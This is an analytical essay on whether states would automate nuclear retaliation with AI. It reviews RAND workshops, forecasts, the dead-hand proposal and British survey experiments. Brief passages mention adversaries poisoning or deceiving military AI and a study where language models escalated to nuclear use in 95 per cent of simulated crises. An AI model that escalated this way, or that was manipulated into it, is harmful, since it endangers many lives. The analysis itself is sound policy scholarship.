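Nineteen people came to the second workshop, in San Francisco. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They discussed whether AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces, whether it should advise leaders in a nuclear crisis, and whether nuclear arms control held any lessons for restraining military AI. The last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. RAND asked them how they would deal with the problems the earlier groups had raised.

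Geist and Lohn describe no session in which participants were asked whether a state would automate the launch of its weapons. The closest they come to a verdict is in a passage about AI as an adviser, where they write that autonomous control is "unlikely to be implemented directly in any of the domestic launchers" or command-and-control platforms. They do not attribute this view to the participants, and "domestic" most naturally means American. RAND's press release made the broader claim that AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely. Neither document reports a vote or a unanimous finding.

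The participants did appear to agree that advanced AI could severely compromise strategic stability and so raise the risk of nuclear war, though they disagreed about how and why. According to the paper's conclusion, they dismissed "the Hollywood nightmare of malevolent AIs" that try to destroy humanity with nuclear weapons. Someone could dismiss that danger and still worry about a doomsday machine, which would do exactly what its builders designed it to do.

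The paper shows only that two RAND researchers, after listening to at most 50 specialists, thought it unlikely that the United States would give AI direct control of its nuclear launchers.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps, which disagreed mainly about futures in which AI improves a great deal by 2040 but still makes mistakes. Geist and Lohn paid little attention to a future in which AI stalls, because nuclear strategy would hardly change, or to one in which AI becomes superintelligent and makes nuclear strategy almost irrelevant.

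The people Geist and Lohn called Complacents thought the jobs that could upset the nuclear balance were too hard for a machine. They believed that judging whether a conflict is about to turn nuclear requires interpreting so many kinds of information that a computer better than people at this task would have to be better than people at almost everything. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, a popular account of the workshops, attributes this kind of doubt to many of the AI experts. Geist and Lohn suspected that Complacents were more common among AI engineers in general than at the workshops, because the engineers who came were unusually interested in AI safety.

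Alarmists worried that AI would make existing nuclear forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance. Some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few participants had firsthand experience of earlier attempts to write such algorithms that left them uneasy, in some cases because the programs worked poorly and could not account for the emotional and ethical sides of a decision.

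Subversionists focused on how an enemy could hack the machine, corrupt its training data, or feed it misleading inputs. They thought a state that knew how to fool its rival's tracking system might feel safer about its hidden missiles. But an attacker might also believe he had found a pattern for launching his missiles that the defender's AI would classify as safe. A government that took this possibility seriously would have a good reason not to rely on a machine for its last line of deterrence.

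All three positions can lead to the prediction that nobody will build a doomsday machine, but improvements in AI would weaken some more than others. The Complacents' reason no longer applies if AI becomes good enough at the job. The Subversionists' reason applies as long as a clever enemy can deceive the system, however capable it is in normal use. The Alarmists' reason for refusing depends less on the technology, but it is about what governments ought to do, so it is weaker evidence of what they will do.

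### What they feared instead

Workshop participants spent most of their time on two other uses of AI: tracking an enemy's mobile missile launchers and advising leaders. Even moderately effective tracking could make a state fear for its ability to retaliate. Advising leaders bears more directly on automatic launch.

Geist and Lohn describe how an AI adviser could gain influence without being connected to the weapons. First, an AI system plays parts of a military wargame better than people can. Commanders then start to treat its suggestions as at least as good as those of their human advisers. Their confidence also grows because they use AI every day to plan routes and answer e-mails, although success at those tasks is no evidence that it would perform well in a nuclear war. The participants thought the riskiest period would come just after a new capability arrived, before anyone understood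 its errors.

Some participants were convinced that humans would never allow a computer to influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Geist and Lohn noticed anecdotally that the split was generational and inferred that the people in charge by 2040 would be more comfortable giving up some control. One subgroup suggested, to be provocative, that an AI system could serve as the whole arms control regime, detecting violations and ruling on them without human input.

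The paper that calls direct autonomous control unlikely also predicts that AI will "almost certainly" gain prominence, eventually or gradually, in decisions about escalation and even launch. Both predictions can be true if a person always gives the final order, but by then that person might depend on AI for nearly everything he knows about the attack. Geist told the World Economic Forum's readers that AI could make war more likely while humans were "still quote-unquote in control".

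Participants in expert workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists considered AI still rather immature but already present in parts of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing (FAS 2025). They expected further uses to arrive gradually. One presenter said many of these, such as logistics and predictive maintenance, pose little if any risk to nuclear control.

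### Why leaders might refuse

Some of the best support for this view is historical. According to Geist and Lohn, neither American nor Soviet officials were inclined to let computers make launch decisions, partly because they wanted to keep those decisions for themselves. They name the Soviet work on a dead hand as the only notable exception.

Automatic retaliation also did not solve most of the problems that leaders wanted nuclear weapons to solve, because it is triggered only by nuclear explosions at home. Governments have used nuclear threats to try to stop rivals from seizing territory, to make them undo something they had already done (compellence), and to get through confrontations without backing down. If John F. Kennedy had had an automatic system in October 1962, he would still have had to decide what to do about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he would also have had to worry about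 the system going off by accident.

An attacker also doesn't have to be certain of retaliation to be deterred. Geist and Lohn quote Denis Healey, a British defence minister, who said that American retaliation had to be only five per cent credible to deter the Russians, but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. His figures were a quip about defending allies, not a measurement. But if he was even roughly right, a state that already has a good chance of striking back gains little deterrence by making retaliation certain.

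*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, takes a bolder version of this view because it sets no end date. It argues mainly that politicians who reach the top are very confident in their own judgement. They would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, so they would hardly let one decide on nuclear war. On this account, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping easily agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, because neither would have considered giving that authority away.

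The commentator expects authoritarian leaders to be even less willing to hand over such a decision. In China the authority to launch belongs to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary. One aim of China's military AI is to let Beijing direct operations more closely. Democratic leaders would also have to worry about voters. The commentator cites a figure that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and thinks a leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would soon be out of office.

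The last part of the argument is that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets and used AI to find and sort targets that kept moving. The commentator contrasts this with nuclear planning, which mostly concerns large targets that planners picked long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. That is useful evidence about the military's general priorities, but the study covered published requests, which would probably not include a secret project on nuclear command.

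### A dead leader has nothing left to guard

The argument about leaders is strongest against a machine that would compete with a living leader. The doomsday machine considered here would act only after the leader had died or lost contact with his forces. He could think of it as carrying out an order he had given in advance, like those in the British prime minister's sealed letters. If he wants retaliation after his death, his main alternative to a machine is to trust subordinates. A ruler who fears a coup might prefer the machine because, unlike a general, it cannot conspire against him.

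Soviet leaders faced a similar choice and preferred officers to a fully automatic system, which supports the sceptics. But that is only one case, and North Korea has since passed a law that calls for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers its command system. It is unclear what "automatic" means there in practice.

Public anger is also a weak barrier where the public doesn't know about the weapon. An American president would need money from Congress and the cooperation of many officers and contractors, some of whom would object and might talk to reporters. The Soviet Union built Perimeter without any public debate. Political resistance is therefore a much better reason to expect restraint from the United States than from Russia or North Korea.

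The AI Frontiers commentary also gives a warning that is in some tension with what it dismisses. It says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, could leave a leader less than ten minutes to decide. It recommends limiting these weapons as a better goal for arms control than keeping AI away from the launch decision. But short warning is one of the main reasons a government might want a dead hand, as with Moscow and the Pershing II. If the commentary is right about hypersonic weapons, governments will face more of this pressure in the years to 2040.

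### What later forecasters estimated

Two later studies produced numerical estimates on related questions, but neither included a question about automatic launch. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, collected predictions from professional forecasters at the forecasting platform Metaculus for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, surveyed experts for IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

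| Study | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn | At most 50 workshop participants, 2017 | How might AI affect nuclear stability by 2040? | It could undermine it; no probabilities |
| Wehsener and colleagues | Forecasters with strong track records | Will neural networks be an essential part of NC3 by 2028, with public evidence of it by 2038? | United States 20%, China 15% |
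| Favaro and colleagues | 30 experts, autumn 2021 | How ready will 12 military technologies be by 2040, and what will they do to stability? | All usable by 2040; net effect negative |

The low Metaculus figures give little support to the idea that governments will keep AI out of nuclear command, because the question counted a system only if credible public reports confirmed it. The question covered jobs such as planning a missile's trajectory, choosing targets and removing noise from signals. One forecaster thought the United States and China would both probably adopt neural networks, but that the public would probably not find out. For the United States, the forecaster put the chance of adoption at 60 per cent and the chance that it would become public at 35 per cent, which multiply to 21 per cent. For China, the figures were 70 and 15 per cent, which multiply to about 10 per cent.

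Secrecy makes any prediction about doomsday machines hard to check. If nobody has reported one by 2040, that will be only moderate evidence that none exists, given how long Perimeter stayed hidden.

Favaro and colleagues asked their experts 54 questions about each technology. Some were closely related to this subject, including how far a technology could improve or degrade NC3, how much it could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and whether it could weaken human control over targeting. On average, the experts expected AI for command, communications and intelligence to strengthen crisis stability, mainly by giving leaders better information. They were more worried about anti-satellite weapons, AI-driven information warfare, lasers and similar directed-energy weapons, and hypersonic missiles. This fits the view that AI's main nuclear dangers lie elsewhere. But the category covered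 everything from sorting intelligence to recommending courses of action, so their answers are not evidence of what they would have thought of a machine that launched weapons by itself.

The survey also covered only the United States, Russia and China. All 30 experts lived in Western Europe or North America, which Favaro and colleagues call a weakness. They suspect that choosing 2040 as the final year encouraged the experts to say that everything would be ready by then. RAND's workshops used the same year because it was the theme of a larger project, and nothing about nuclear weapons or AI makes it a natural limit.

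### What "unlikely" leaves open

The RAND groups were small, and all three met in the United States. The workshops' rules barred Geist and Lohn from naming the participants, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had first-hand knowledge of Russian, Chinese or North Korean nuclear command. The participants probably knew the American system best, so their judgement deserves most weight there.

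AI has also changed a great deal since the final workshop on 9 June 2017. Three days later, researchers at Google released the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect AI to play parts of military wargames at superhuman levels by 2040, and mentioned that DeepMind was working on StarCraft, a computer war game far more complicated than Go. Its program reached the top league of human players in 2019.

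Experts have a poor record on such questions. Favaro and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts did no better than non-experts.

This progress weakens the Complacents' position most. The AI Frontiers commentator, writing nine years after the workshops, accepts that capabilities have come a long way and relies instead on two other technical objections, that enemies can still manipulate what an AI system perceives and that there are no data from real nuclear wars to train one on. Better AI also does not by itself make anyone want a doomsday machine, even though it makes one easier to attempt. The commentary mentions a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, and leaders who hear about such results may become even less willing to hand over a launch decision.

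The word "unlikely" is also imprecise. Favaro and colleagues cite research showing that such words can hide large disagreements between experts, since one person may mean a chance of one in three and another a chance of one in a hundred. The difference matters more when the prediction covers all nine nuclear states. If each had a 2 per cent chance of building a doomsday machine by 2040, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it would be about 37 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since real states are not independent or equally likely to build one. Still, someone could reasonably think each state unlikely to build the machine and not be confident that all nine will refrain until 2040.

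A nuclear state has enough time to build such a weapon. The Soviet Union took about eleven years to build Perimeter with the computers of the time. A state that started today could take two years longer and still finish before 2040.

The prediction also depends on what counts as such a weapon. According to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, there is broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not defined which actions this covers. A government could have a person switch a system on, let the machine do everything after that, and still claim that humans were in control.

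If Victor Khalin is right about the upgraded Perimeter's automatic mode, Russia may already have such a weapon and would not have to build anything more. Neither the RAND workshops nor the later forecasters estimated how likely Russia's leaders are to use that mode.

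## The case for automatic retaliation: making the threat believable

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an experimental study of automated nuclear threats, reports that very few scholars want any state to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. Even most of those who welcome AI elsewhere in nuclear command see a substantial risk in taking people out of the launch decision. The best-known exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American deterrence specialists with long experience of the Defense Department's nuclear work, who think the United States needs its own dead hand.

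Lowther and McGiffin have not won over American conservatives in general. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to understand how wars escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The reasoning behind a dead hand is much older than Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, however, and some of it holds up better.

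### Too little time to decide

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new weapons might soon leave an American president too little time to respond to an attack, a problem they called attack-time compression. American officials had remained confident through the missile age that they could act in time, but Lowther and McGiffin thought this confidence was outdated. They quoted a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles are slower but avoid radar by flying low and taking roundabout routes, and a Russian firm markets a launcher that looks like a shipping container. An enemy might use such missiles to knock out command posts and communication links before the main attack.

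The American command system has to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, in that order. Lowther and McGiffin suggested making the decision first. The president would choose in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that suited it, and send the orders. They said this would go far beyond Perimeter, because the machine would assess the attack and select the response itself.

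Lowther and McGiffin also described three alternatives. One was for the United States to build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting intercontinental missiles on trucks and trains instead of in silos. They conceded that this might deter an enemy. But it would mean redesigning a modernisation programme projected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and accepting that many Americans, possibly including the president, would die before the country responded.

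Under a policy of pre-emption, the president would instead use better intelligence about an enemy's preparations to strike first once an attack looked imminent. They called this "antithetical to American values" but thought it might be preferable to the destruction of American society. Alternatively, Washington could shorten its enemies' decision time too, by placing missiles close to their territory until they agreed to arms control. In their view, such pressure produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. This approach would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part.

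Lowther and McGiffin listed the drawbacks of each alternative without ruling any out, and wrote that whether America built the AI system or took another path was "not our primary concern". But they gave too little attention to forces that can survive an attack. A state with such forces can wait, so it does not need to decide in six minutes. Their worry that the president might die in the attack is an objection to relying on the president alone. Predelegation would address it, as would a machine that passed authority to surviving officers. Neither requires automatic launch, and Lowther and McGiffin did not consider combining either with more survivable forces.

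Their account of Perimeter's effect on the United States is also doubtful. They wrote that after Washington learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. That would be good evidence that a dead hand deters decapitation. But Perimeter became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the claim could be true only if part of the American government had secretly known about it before then.

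### Lowther's reply to his critics

Lowther and McGiffin's article attracted a lot of criticism, and some critics joked that they wanted to hand nuclear decisions to something like an Amazon Echo. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied seven weeks later that critics had made a straw man of the article. He admitted that he and McGiffin had chosen the title to provoke. But they had offered AI as one of four options, and they had mainly written about a neglected command system that they thought needed a complete redesign.

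His most substantial answer was about error. He wrote that sceptics expect AI to be perfect before it can replace people, although people make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. The United States has avoided nuclear disaster through several layers of safeguards rather than perfect officers, and an AI system would need layers too. The comparison is fair because both systems are imperfect. But people are one of the present layers, and they are useful partly because they fail in different ways from sensors and computers, so a system without them would need another source of independent checks.

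Lowther accepted that AI had serious limitations in 2019 but did not expect all of them to last. He also thought that competition with Russia and China, which he considered free of Western scruples, might push the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders confidently said it never would. He may be right about how frightened governments behave, but that does not show that following its rivals would make the United States safer.

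### The 2024 version

Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin were much less ambivalent. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they pointed to China's nuclear expansion, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal, and explained in more detail how an American system might work.

After an election, the new president would review a comprehensive set of possible first strikes with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises of the nuclear command system. A president facing a real attack might therefore have less than ten minutes to make a decision he had never practised. This is one of their best points, but a president could rehearse these decisions without a machine that can launch weapons.

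The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster than today's system and show the president the response closest to the one he had chosen in advance. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest of his choices, and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so.

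Lowther and McGiffin say this approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president would already have made the decisions. But the machine would still have to judge which of his scenarios was closest to the real attack. Suppose he had prepared one response to a strike on remote missile fields and a much larger one to a strike on cities. If the enemy then hit an air base on the edge of a city, the machine would have to choose between the two responses.

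Lowther and McGiffin propose a safeguard against errors in the data. Several algorithms of different designs would assess the same information, and a human would step in if they disagreed. This could work well while someone is in charge. But a dead hand is meant for when the leaders may be dead or out of reach, and Lowther and McGiffin do not explain who would settle a disagreement then.

Automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons whether or not the president was alive, so it is not really a dead hand in the Soviet sense. It could also launch before anything had exploded, so it would have less evidence than Perimeter. It would count as a doomsday machine if the president had chosen an all-out response rather than a small, measured one.

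### Why giving up control can make a threat believable

Lowther and McGiffin worry that a president might be unable to retaliate. An older argument is that a leader who could retaliate might choose not to. Once missiles have destroyed his country, firing back saves nobody and may bring further attacks on the survivors, so a leader who considered only the consequences from then on would have no reason to do it. If the enemy expects him to reason this way, the threat of retaliation won't deter an attack.

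The American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote influential books on bargaining and nuclear strategy in the 1960s, thought a state could escape this problem by giving up its freedom to choose. His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the car and the other sees him do it, the other has to swerve or die. Nobody would choose a head-on collision, but the threat is believable because the first driver can no longer swerve.

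Schelling also considered a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, quotes him as saying that the more automatic such a device is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". An enemy may push a human leader a little at a time to see whether he will give in, prolonging the danger with each push, but this achieves nothing against a machine. Schelling also recognized that such a device "automatically engulfs us both in war" if the wrong combination comes up on any given day.

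States can also raise the risk of war without giving up full control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell Schelling's example of two roped climbers in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study. One climber cannot plausibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip, until the other gives in. Leaders do something similar when they put weapons on alert, stake their reputations on public threats or give launch authority to junior officers. In each case, someone still has to decide to launch, and a rational enemy may doubt that anyone would. But "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", as the political scientist Dan Reiter writes in a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote.

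The argument for automatic retaliation does not depend on AI. A simple circuit can retaliate regardless of the consequences just as a neural network can, and its owner can more easily tell the enemy which actions would trigger it.

Lowther and McGiffin's design only partly satisfies Schelling's conditions. The enemy has to know about the commitment, so Lowther and McGiffin would have the president announce automatic mode, which would end Washington's deliberate ambiguity about when it would launch. The state also has to be unable to back out, but a president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back, and an enemy could use the crisis to press him to do so. He would lose that ability only if he died or lost contact with the system, so the commitment would be better at deterring a sudden decapitation strike than at deterring an enemy in a long confrontation.

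Making the system impossible to switch off would solve this problem. It would also bring back Kahn's objection that no human being could intervene.

A commitment also adds less when the enemy already believes the threat, and retaliation for a nuclear attack is the most believable nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a long dispute over whether nuclear threats help states get what they want. Sceptics think such threats are seldom believable when made for offensive purposes, but they make an exception for self-defence against an attack that could destroy the country. An attacker who plans to kill a government can expect the survivors to be very angry, and Johnson cites research on the psychology of revenge that helps explain why leaders would retaliate even if they gained nothing by it.

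A state that fears decapitation should worry more that its leaders will be killed than that they will lose their nerve. An officer given launch authority in advance could retaliate for them but might refuse, and using a machine would remove that risk. How much this matters depends on how likely retaliation must seem to deter an attacker.

### How sure of retaliation an attacker has to be

A simple calculation shows how this works. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose an attacker gains G if he destroys the enemy's leadership and suffers no retaliation, and loses L if the enemy retaliates. He thinks the probability of retaliation is r. His expected result from attacking is:

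(1 − r) × G − r × L

Assume for now that he neither gains nor loses anything by leaving the enemy alone. Attacking is then worse than doing nothing if the expected result is below zero, which is the case when:

r > G / (G + L)

Let G, the attacker's gain from a successful attack, be 1, and let L, his loss if he suffers retaliation, be 99. He can then expect to gain from attacking only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below 1 per cent. If he thinks it is 90 per cent, his expected result is −89. If a machine raises it to 99 per cent, his expected result is −98. He would be foolish to attack in either case, so the machine has added nothing to deterrence. The machine would matter if he had thought retaliation only 0.5 per cent likely without it, because he could then have expected a small gain from attacking.

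To be below the threshold, the attacker has to believe that killing the leaders would reduce the chance of retaliation almost to zero, and that no submarine captain, missile crew or surviving general would find a way to respond.

The threshold is higher if the attacker expects weak retaliation. He may think that an enemy whose leaders had been killed could mount only a poorly coordinated response, and that his missile defences would stop most of it. If this reduced L to 9, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. A machine that coordinated the surviving forces could then strengthen deterrence by making retaliation both more likely and more destructive.

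The assumption that doing nothing costs nothing makes a bigger difference. In a severe crisis, the attacker may believe that the enemy is about to strike him anyway. If he expects waiting to cost him C, the threshold becomes:

(G + C) / (G + L)

With G and L at their original values, the threshold is 51 per cent when C is 50 and 96 per cent when C is 95. In the second case, raising the probability of retaliation from 90 to 99 per cent would prevent an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Near-certain retaliation is most valuable here, but only against an attacker who already thinks he faces catastrophe if he waits. An automatic system on the other side could make him think so, because fear that it might launch by mistake would raise C and therefore the threshold.

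Automating the order does not protect the weapons. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that enough of them will survive a first strike, no command system can make retaliation more than 60 per cent likely. The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"* quotes Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, as saying that Perimeter was working and had even been improved, but that Russia could launch only the missiles that survived the first attack.

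Real leaders do not work with figures like these. A reckless leader may convince himself that his plan cannot fail and ignore a small chance of disaster. A threat of certain retaliation might sway him more than a threat of likely retaliation, so automation might deter some leaders who, by the arithmetic, should already have been deterred. But a leader that sure of his plan might also believe he could disable the machine.

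### Waiting out a doubtful warning

Veterans of the Soviet programme defend Perimeter on different grounds. Valery Yarynich and a second source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that it was never meant as a traditional doomsday machine. In a passage that WarfareSims reproduces, Thompson writes that the Soviets built it to deter themselves. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads", meaning Soviet leaders and officers who might want to launch too early.

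A leader who receives a warning of incoming missiles can launch at once or wait to see whether it is real. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, but if the warning is true and he waits, he may be killed before he can give the order. A dead hand makes waiting less risky, because he can activate it and know that retaliation will follow even if he is killed. If no missiles arrive, he switches it off.

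Another illustrative calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the leader thinks that starting a needless war would be exactly as bad as failing to retaliate for a real attack. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, and d the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of retaliation. He should launch only if p × d is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as:

p > 1 / (1 + d)

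If waiting reduces the chance of retaliation by 80 percentage points, a leader should launch once he thinks the warning is 56 per cent likely to be real. If a dead hand cuts that reduction to 5 points, he should wait until he is 95 per cent sure. A leader who cared more about avoiding a needless war than about revenge would wait for stronger evidence in both cases.

This argument is in some ways better than the one about believable threats. It does not depend on what the enemy knows, so it could hold for a secret system like Perimeter. It also addresses a problem that worried American officials. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to a new option in the US war plan for launching missiles while under attack. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019) records his view that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish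 that American missiles were under attack. He also complained that missiles launched this way would hit empty Soviet silos. A president who trusted his forces to retaliate without him would have needed such an option less.

But the veterans' argument supports a dead hand, not automatic launch. The leader only needs to be confident that somebody will retaliate if he dies, and officers in a protected bunker can give him that confidence. Some leaders might trust a machine more than their officers, particularly if they doubted the officers would obey. Automatic launch would make waiting even easier for those leaders, but the gain would be small if the officers were already likely to act.

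In their 2024 article, Lowther and McGiffin borrow from this argument. They write that Perimeter let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike and still be able to respond, and that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose. In automatic mode, though, their system would respond to incoming weapons before they landed. It would launch on a doubtful warning, which is what Perimeter's veterans say they were trying to prevent.

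There is also little evidence that Perimeter restrained anyone. Thompson writes that it filled that role well during the hottest days of the Cold War, but some of those days came before it entered service, including the false missile warning of 1983 and the Soviet alarm that year over Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise. There is no public record of a Soviet leader holding his fire in a later crisis because he trusted the system.

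A dead hand also doesn't help a leader who fears losing his missiles on the ground, and he has to activate it at a dangerous moment. Blair (1993), whose newspaper article revealed Perimeter to the public, wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch but that it "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis". The veterans would have to show that, by giving leaders time, a dead hand prevents more launches than it might cause by error.

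Yarynich eventually argued both that Perimeter had originally restrained its owners and that it could now deter Russia's enemies, if Russia publicised it. He told Thompson that "it's nonsense not to talk about Perimeter" because keeping quiet would make future crises riskier.

### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so there is no record of how governments respond to one. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

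In one version of the scenario, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the second, he announced that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order, and in the second they also confirmed that the system was switched on. Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

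In the first experiment, each member of the public read one of the two versions. That experiment included a line saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the line from the second experiment because it might have exaggerated the contrast and a real system might have an override. The third experiment tested members of Parliament with the milder wording. Because so few were available, each read both versions, in random order.

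| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference (39.1% automated, 38.5% not) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher if automated | No significant difference | About 9 points higher if automated |
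| Expected risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference (28.2% automated, 26.3% not) |

Automating the threat made a modest difference. In the first experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it in each version. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to make people feel more threatened by Russia and more willing to spend on defence. They found neither effect, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already raised those feelings close to their limit.

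The results for the politicians are harder to interpret. They were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, even though they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. This does not fit Schelling's explanation that giving up control works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been more cautious because they were less certain of their estimates when dealing with a machine, which nobody can bargain with. Another possibility is that an automated threat, being unprecedented, would be easier to use as an excuse for backing down. Johnson similarly suggests that leaders may lose less face by giving way to a mechanism than to a rival.

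The nine-percentage-point difference among the 117 politicians also amounts to only about ten or eleven members of Parliament. On the full seven-point scale of support and opposition, the average difference was only 0.18 of a point. It was statistically significant, but a finding this small needs repeating with other politicians and other crises before anyone bases policy on it.

Experiments like these are good at isolating the effect of a single change. All the respondents read about the same invasion and the same red line, so automation probably explains the difference in their answers. Hypothetical scenarios are much less useful for predicting what a government would do. The respondents had no colleagues to argue with, no new intelligence, and nothing to lose if they chose badly. Few members of Parliament would take part in a real decision, and most are not experts on nuclear weapons.

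The scenario also differs from the one a doomsday machine is meant to prevent. Nobody had tried to kill Putin, and the threatened response was one or more nuclear weapons rather than massive retaliation. He made the threat to protect a conquest, and a conventional NATO operation would have triggered the response. The experiments therefore measure coercion and provide no direct evidence that automation would deter a decapitation strike. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that some leaders without secure retaliatory forces might want automation to deter such a strike, but they leave the question to later research.

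The focus on coercion raises a problem for advocates, however, because a government that built an automatic system to protect itself could also use it to make offensive threats. Other states might see the system as aggressive even if its owner considered it defensive. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from their results that states may be tempted to automate, but they say clearly that this does not mean states should.

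The respondents also did not have to wonder whether the system was real. A follow-up article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), explains why a real government would have trouble proving it. The government could hardly share the computer code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Rivals know that leaders dislike giving up control. And if automated threats work, a state has good reason to claim it has such a system without risking building one. The article adds that the claim might still have some effect, because an enemy may back down if he sees even a modest chance that it is true.

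Even a small chance that an automatic system exists can deter an attacker, but that does not help the case for building one. Suppose an attacker will be deterred if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent. If he is sure that no human would retaliate after a decapitation strike, but thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an automatic system exists and would work, he will be deterred. A 2 per cent chance that a few surviving officers would retaliate would also deter him, and the state would not have had to automate anything. Russian claims that the upgraded Perimeter can run in automatic mode also call for caution, since Moscow could benefit from making them whether or not its leaders would ever use that mode.

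## The case against: how automatic retaliation could cause a war

An automatic system built to deter a surprise attack would also be in place during false alarms, conventional wars and crises that nobody intends to turn nuclear. Most specialists oppose such systems because of what could happen in those situations.

Geist and Lohn warn that automatic retaliation can strengthen first-strike stability and still damage crisis stability. In a confrontation, the system might launch by mistake or frighten a rival into acting first. Both the benefit and the danger arise because no human decision comes between the trigger and the launch.

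### The replies to Lowther and McGiffin

The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand drew replies within weeks. The bluntest came from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and said nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), his immediate answer on reading the proposal was "No. We do not." One reason he gave for caution was that the technology was immature, but better technology has not changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security work, yet he still thinks the risks of much faster launch decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

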